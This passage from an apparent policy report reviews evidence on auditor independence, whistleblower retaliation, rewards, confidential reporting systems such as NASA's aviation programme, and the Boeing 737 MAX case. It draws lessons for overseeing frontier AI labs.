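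The best evidence that independence can be improved comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

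Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but according to the repeat measurements, 59% did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several rules together, we can't tell which change mattered most.

In a similar system for AI, labs would pay into a common fund, and an overseer would use it to hire evaluators and assign them to labs at random. An evaluator would then no longer lose its next job for writing a harsh report. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the tests, although a result about a model's behaviour is harder to reproduce than a reading from a chimney. Random assignment would also be difficult at first, because few organisations can do this work and many of their staff have worked at the labs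 or hope to.

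## What other industries show about retaliation, rewards and confidential reporting

AI labs have had only a handful of public disputes over disclosure, too few to show whether protecting or paying people who speak up helps. Researchers have much more data on fraud, factory safety and aviation. But most studies can cover only cases that left a record, so they largely leave out employees who kept quiet.

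### Who speaks up and what it costs them

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation; the figure is a range because some cases were unclear. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal, and four people received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of about half of the whistleblowers and helped the careers of 17–30%.

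At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third had a grudge. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it.

The lists consist of famous people whose disclosures succeeded, so the retaliation figure could be too high or too low. Famous cases may involve more retaliation than ordinary ones because a dismissal makes a better news story. But the lists also leave out employees who never spoke up because they were threatened.

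In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004, drawn from shareholder lawsuits after removing those that looked frivolous. They searched news reports to find out who first exposed each fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. Some cases credited to journalists may also have begun with a secret tip from an employee, so employees probably matter more than the 17% suggests.

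Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) points out that this figure comes from only 17 people. The paper itself covers over 5,000 lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012 under the False Claims Act. This American law lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep 15–30% of what the government recovers. According to the employees' court papers, firms retaliated in 79% of cases, fired the employee in more than a third and opened an internal investigation in only 6%.

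The long-term damage looks smaller. Dey and colleagues traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site and found that 52% had moved to a job at least as good as their old one. Up to ten years later, whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3–8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues at the same firm, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. But the researchers had to infer each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood. Somebody who took a large pay cut and stayed in the same house would show no loss, so the true loss could be considerably higher. The losses fell mainly on rank-and-file employees, while managers seemed to suffer little, according to the researchers' summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*.

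All three studies cover people who seriously challenged their employer, so the risk of retaliation for an ordinary complaint is probably lower. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) cites earlier work by Near and Miceli that found retaliation rates of between 6% and 38%. A lab employee who judges the risk from famous cases may therefore overestimate it and stay silent at a lab that would have listened.

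### More complaints, fewer lawsuits

Firms with more internal whistleblowing reports went on to face fewer major lawsuits and lower government fines, according to *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020). The study used nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed American firms, supplied by NAVEX Global, which runs the reporting hotlines. When a board sees complaints rise, then, it does not necessarily mean that the company is getting worse.

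A firm that used its internal reporting system one standard deviation more than average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements, according to *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of an earlier draft of the study. Such firms didn't have more reports to regulators.

These are only associations. A well-run company may both advertise its hotline and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the same draft found that firms with weaker governance used their systems less. The researchers also couldn't read the reports, so they don't know how many were important. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that it is a good sign when a hotline receives few reports. If labs start to publish how many internal reports they receive, as campaigners want, an overseer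 who praised the lab with the fewest would give every lab a reason to discourage reports.

Congress required hotlines because of concerns about accounting, but accounting made up only 0.7% of the reports. Workplace safety made up 8.1%, and personnel matters such as harassment 54.9%. A lab's hotline would probably also receive mostly personnel complaints, so whoever reads the reports has to be able to recognise the rare one about a dangerous model.

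### Making retaliation less painful or more expensive

A government can encourage reports by reducing the financial harm of losing a job. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which do this without changing what workers know. After the increases, employees sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

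This is good evidence that the expected cost of retaliation, r in the basic model, deters people from making genuine reports to regulators. The study is less useful for deciding how to help an AI engineer, because state unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of the engineer's salary and none of their shares. Factory hazards are also easier to confirm than a disputed test result.

The alternative is to make retaliation more expensive for the employer. American employers can normally dismiss a worker for any reason, but state courts gradually made an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. The exception came to cover workers who claimed compensation for an injury and, from 1981, whistleblowers. The number of states that had adopted it rose from one in 1970 to 42 by 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and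 Koval, 2022) compared states before and after adopting the exception and found that it reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%. The improvement began within a year and lasted for several years.

Laws passed by state legislatures for the same purpose had less effect on average, and worked mainly where the penalties were large. Under the courts' exception, employees could win punitive damages, which can far exceed lost pay. By contrast, the federal safety law of 1970 gave workers a right to complain but set no fine for employers who punished them. In a 1990 government report, fewer than 10% of the safety agency's inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear.

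Johnson and colleagues can't separate the effects of protecting whistleblowers and protecting injury claims. The exception also helped most where workers had a union, and most lab staff don't have one. But the importance of penalties may explain why Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection led more employees to expose fraud. The Labor Department dismissed most of the early claims under that act (see the section on laws), so employers had little to fear from it.

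### When protection attracts false reports

Employers worry that an employee who expects to be fired will invent a complaint to gain protection. Outsiders rarely know how many complaints in actual workplaces are false, so Mechtenberg and colleagues studied the problem in a laboratory with 600 participants, nearly all of them students in Hamburg.

In each round, an employer could profit by breaking a rule, at the expense of a bystander. An employee could report the employer, truthfully or falsely. A prosecutor then decided whether to pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could fire the employee unless a rule prevented it. About half of the employees were unproductive, and employers wanted to replace those employees whether or not they reported anything.

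| Who gets protection | Misconduct reported (unproductive / productive employees) | Innocent employers reported (unproductive / productive employees) | Reports investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% |
| Anyone who reports | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% |
| Only those whose report an investigation confirms | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% |

When every report brought protection, employees reported nearly all misconduct, but unproductive ones also accused most of the innocent employers. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%, and prosecutors investigated fewer of the reports. Misconduct didn't decline, because an employer who broke the rule in front of a productive employee became less likely to be investigated. The average chance fell from about 66% without protection to about 60% with it, even though the employee was much more likely to report.

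Protecting only confirmed reports removed most of the false ones, but this approach is risky where investigators make mistakes. In another version of the experiment, investigators missed 30% of misconduct. The share of employers who broke the rule rose from 20% to 32% when their employee was unproductive, and from 46% to 65% when the employee was productive. An agency that investigates a frontier model might easily miss more than 30%, and an honest employee could wait years for a court to confirm the report.

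The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Senders lost nothing by making false reports, and every report looked the same to the prosecutor, whereas a real employee can attach test logs. Prosecutors also decided case by case. In the inspection model discussed earlier, the overseer commits to its inspection rates in advance, so doubtful tips could not make it inspect less.

### Do rewards work?

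The best natural comparison for judging rewards is between healthcare and other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere, according to Dyck and colleagues. The government pays for much American healthcare, so healthcare employees can often sue under the False Claims Act and collect a reward. The successful ones in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Frivolous lawsuits were no more common in healthcare than elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and how hierarchical firms were. The sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers, though, so a few cases could change the percentages noticeably.

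Dey and colleagues have stronger evidence from three appeals-court decisions that increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain in some parts of the country but not in others. Courts in the affected districts then received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average suit 36.5% longer, and a slightly larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted made-up claims, the department would presumably have dropped more suits early.

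Companies also fear that rewards will tempt staff to skip internal channels, as they do in Iwasaki's model once a reward is large enough. Dey and colleagues found no drop in the share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally. An earlier paper by the same team, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), put that share at 50%, well below the 18 out of 22 in the pharmaceutical study that Iwasaki cites. Whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at firms with weaker governance, so a lab can probably influence whether staff report internally first more than the reward does. These figures, like the pharmaceutical ones, leave out employees whose company fixed the problem.

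### Motives and false claims

Whether money is the right incentive depends on why people report. Heyes and Kapur's 2009 model distinguishes employees who want to clear their conscience, protect the public or hurt their employer. An employee who only wants a clear conscience may report even if the authority rarely follows up. One who wants to protect the public will stop reporting once follow-up becomes rare, so the authority has to investigate more tips to keep receiving them. An authority that hears mostly from people with grudges has more reason to check before it acts.

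Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, at least 40% of whom had doubted that anyone would act on their report. This suggests that results mattered to them, and a payment is a poor substitute for a competent investigation. Money was a motive for 27%, but only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could pay them. Some psychologists and economists worry that rewards weaken moral motives, and Beri and Baker report that experiments on this question have had conflicting results.

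Rewards can also weaken deterrence if false reports succeed too often. A lab has a reason to obey a rule only if obeying makes a penalty less likely. The deterrent therefore equals the penalty multiplied by the difference between the chance of paying it after a violation and the chance of paying it when innocent. The numbers below are invented and assume a penalty of 100.

| Reward | Chance of penalty, guilty lab | Chance of penalty, innocent lab | Deterrent |
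|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 18 |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Very large | 55% | 30% | 25 |

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) finds that the best reward doesn't simply rise with what whistleblowers stand to lose. Beri and Baker cite it to support paying AI whistleblowers more than other programmes do, because AI whistleblowers give up lucrative careers. That is reasonable up to a point, but a reward big enough to tempt a millionaire engineer could also attract many false reports. Givati also finds that rewards are a better investment than extra investigators when the risk of false reports is small.

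Courts therefore have to be good at telling true reports from false ones. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo conclude in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that larger rewards need tougher sanctions for fraudulent reports, and that reward programmes aren't viable where courts are imprecise. This is a serious objection to rewards in AI. A court can compare a hospital's bills with its patients' records, but experts may honestly disagree about whether a test showed that a model was dangerous. Punishing every report that turned out to be wrong would silence those experts, so the sanctions should apply only to deliberate lies.

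### The SEC's programme, and what a reward could be a share of

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects from sanctions their information leads to. In the 2024 fiscal year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, about one for every 530 tips. Many tips were no doubt worthless, but critics also say the SEC's whistleblower office has too few people to read them. A large award does little to raise p, the chance that a report changes anything, if nobody reads the tip. According to *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), employees often don't know about regulators' programmes or doubt that the regulator will investigate.

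Copying the SEC's percentages for AI would achieve little under current American law. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000. The engineer in the earlier example lost about $1.11 million by going two years without pay. If she had a 20% chance of an award, her expected payment would be $60,000. At those odds, the penalty would have to be about $18.5 million for a 30% share to cover her loss on average. Under the EU's AI Act, the largest fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in turnover, and a 10% share would be $120 million. But EU law doesn't require member states to pay whistleblowers.

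When a danger breaks no law, there is no fine to share with the employee who reports it. A government could instead pay a fixed award from a fund that all frontier labs contribute to, once technical experts confirm that the lab's records match the report. An employee could earn this award for an early warning, before anyone was hurt. A share of a fine can encourage employees to wait, since the fine may grow with the damage.

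Beri and Baker argue that a reward must be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise the company and the whistleblower could stage a violation and split the profit. A fund that paid whistleblowers while the lab paid nothing would break this rule. The government could bill the lab for each award, but that amounts to a fine and would need a law authorizing it.

Insuring employees against retaliation might be safer than offering a prize for reporting. The fund could replace the pay and vested shares that employees lose after a good-faith report to the authority, whether or not experts later agree with the report. The unemployment-benefit study suggests that reducing such losses encourages genuine complaints. Because employees would not profit from reporting, they would have little reason to invent a complaint unless they expected to be fired anyway.

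The legal basis for American reward programmes is also less secure than their age suggests. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that a whistleblower can't constitutionally pursue a False Claims Act suit that the government declines to join, and the government appealed, according to the Daily Journal. Defendants were still raising such challenges in April 2026 (*Major Whistleblower Decisions of 2026*). Agency awards for tips, like the SEC's, don't involve a private person suing on the government's behalf.

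### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

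Each report has a strip with the sender's name and contact details. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, can call the sender to clear up anything confusing. They then return the strip with a date stamp and keep no copy. Before a report enters the public database, they remove details that could identify the people or companies involved. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

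The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days can present the stamped strip and avoid a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

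By the late 2010s, the system received about 100,000 reports a year. In the basic model, this means that a report can reduce the employee's expected punishment instead of increasing it. Ercole's proposed amnesty for hospital witnesses relies on a similar incentive. NASA also sends alerts about urgent hazards and publishes a monthly newsletter based on reports, so pilots can see that somebody reads the reports.

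The large number of reports doesn't prove that the system prevents accidents. Flying became safer for many reasons, and we have no comparable country or period without the system as a control. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because some people report more readily than others. Most importantly for AI, the reports mainly describe honest mistakes. The immunity protects a pilot's licence from the FAA, but it would not stop an airline from firing a pilot who accused its managers of fraud.

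### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aviation also provides a case in which formal channels failed. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

Some people at Boeing had seen signs of danger. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff described a 2012 simulator test in their final report of September 2020. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked by email whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing went ahead with the single-sensor design and didn't tell the FAA about the simulator result.

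The FAA should have received this information through Boeing employees. It had delegated much of its certification work to them, and they were supposed to represent the agency inside the company. But Boeing paid them and decided their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Boeing also had a lot to lose by raising the alarm. It was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. Telling the FAA more about MCAS could have made that training necessary. This potential loss is a large h in the basic model. It gave managers a strong reason to ignore a warning, even if they routinely fixed cheaper problems.

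In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and he urged Boeing to halt production temporarily. Boeing kept the line running. His case shows that a senior employee could raise a serious concern directly with the right executive and still fail to get production stopped. Investigators didn't attribute the 737 MAX crashes to the factory problems he described, so we can't say that listening to him would have prevented them.

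One disaster can't show how often such channels fail, and the same system of delegated certification had approved many safe aircraft. Warnings also look clearer afterwards than they did at the time. But pilots reported to an agency that had nothing to lose from honest reports, whereas the engineers' concerns went first to the people who would have to pay for the repair. The auditors and safety staff whom labs are appointing under the White House Accord could end up in a similar position to the FAA's representatives at Boeing if the lab controls their pay and nobody outside reads their findings.

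### Few firms, valuable shares and disputed evidence

The findings about fear and trust probably apply to AI labs, because they reflect ordinary concerns about losing a job or being ignored. The effect sizes are much less likely to apply.

A dismissed hospital accountant can look for work at thousands of other organisations, but a researcher who trains frontier models has only a few possible employers, whose managers often know one another. The finding that about half of whistleblowers moved to an equal or better job may therefore be too optimistic for AI. Removing names from a report also protects staff less at a lab, because far fewer people could have written it. A reporting body like NASA's could still collect reports of common mistakes, such as leaving a test network open to the internet, particularly if several labs took part and the law limited the penalties for honest errors.

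Rewards offset less of the potential loss for employees with valuable shares. Dey and colleagues estimate that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of the average income loss they measured. For an Anthropic engineer on the median package of $557,000, the same amount would cover three months' pay. An employee with valuable shares may also lose money if a true report lowers the company's value, and neither a ban on retaliation nor back pay would make up for that loss.

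The studies are also mostly about conduct that was already illegal, such as false bills to the government or violations of safety rules. An inspector who finds a missing guard on a machine can usually cite a rule, so extra complaints quickly lead to penalties. An AI regulator that received an accurate report of a dangerous capability might have to work out what the test results meant, and then whether any law required the lab to act. It would receive more reports if lab employees had less to fear from retaliation, but without technical staff and a clear rule to enforce, it could be unable to act on many credible warnings.
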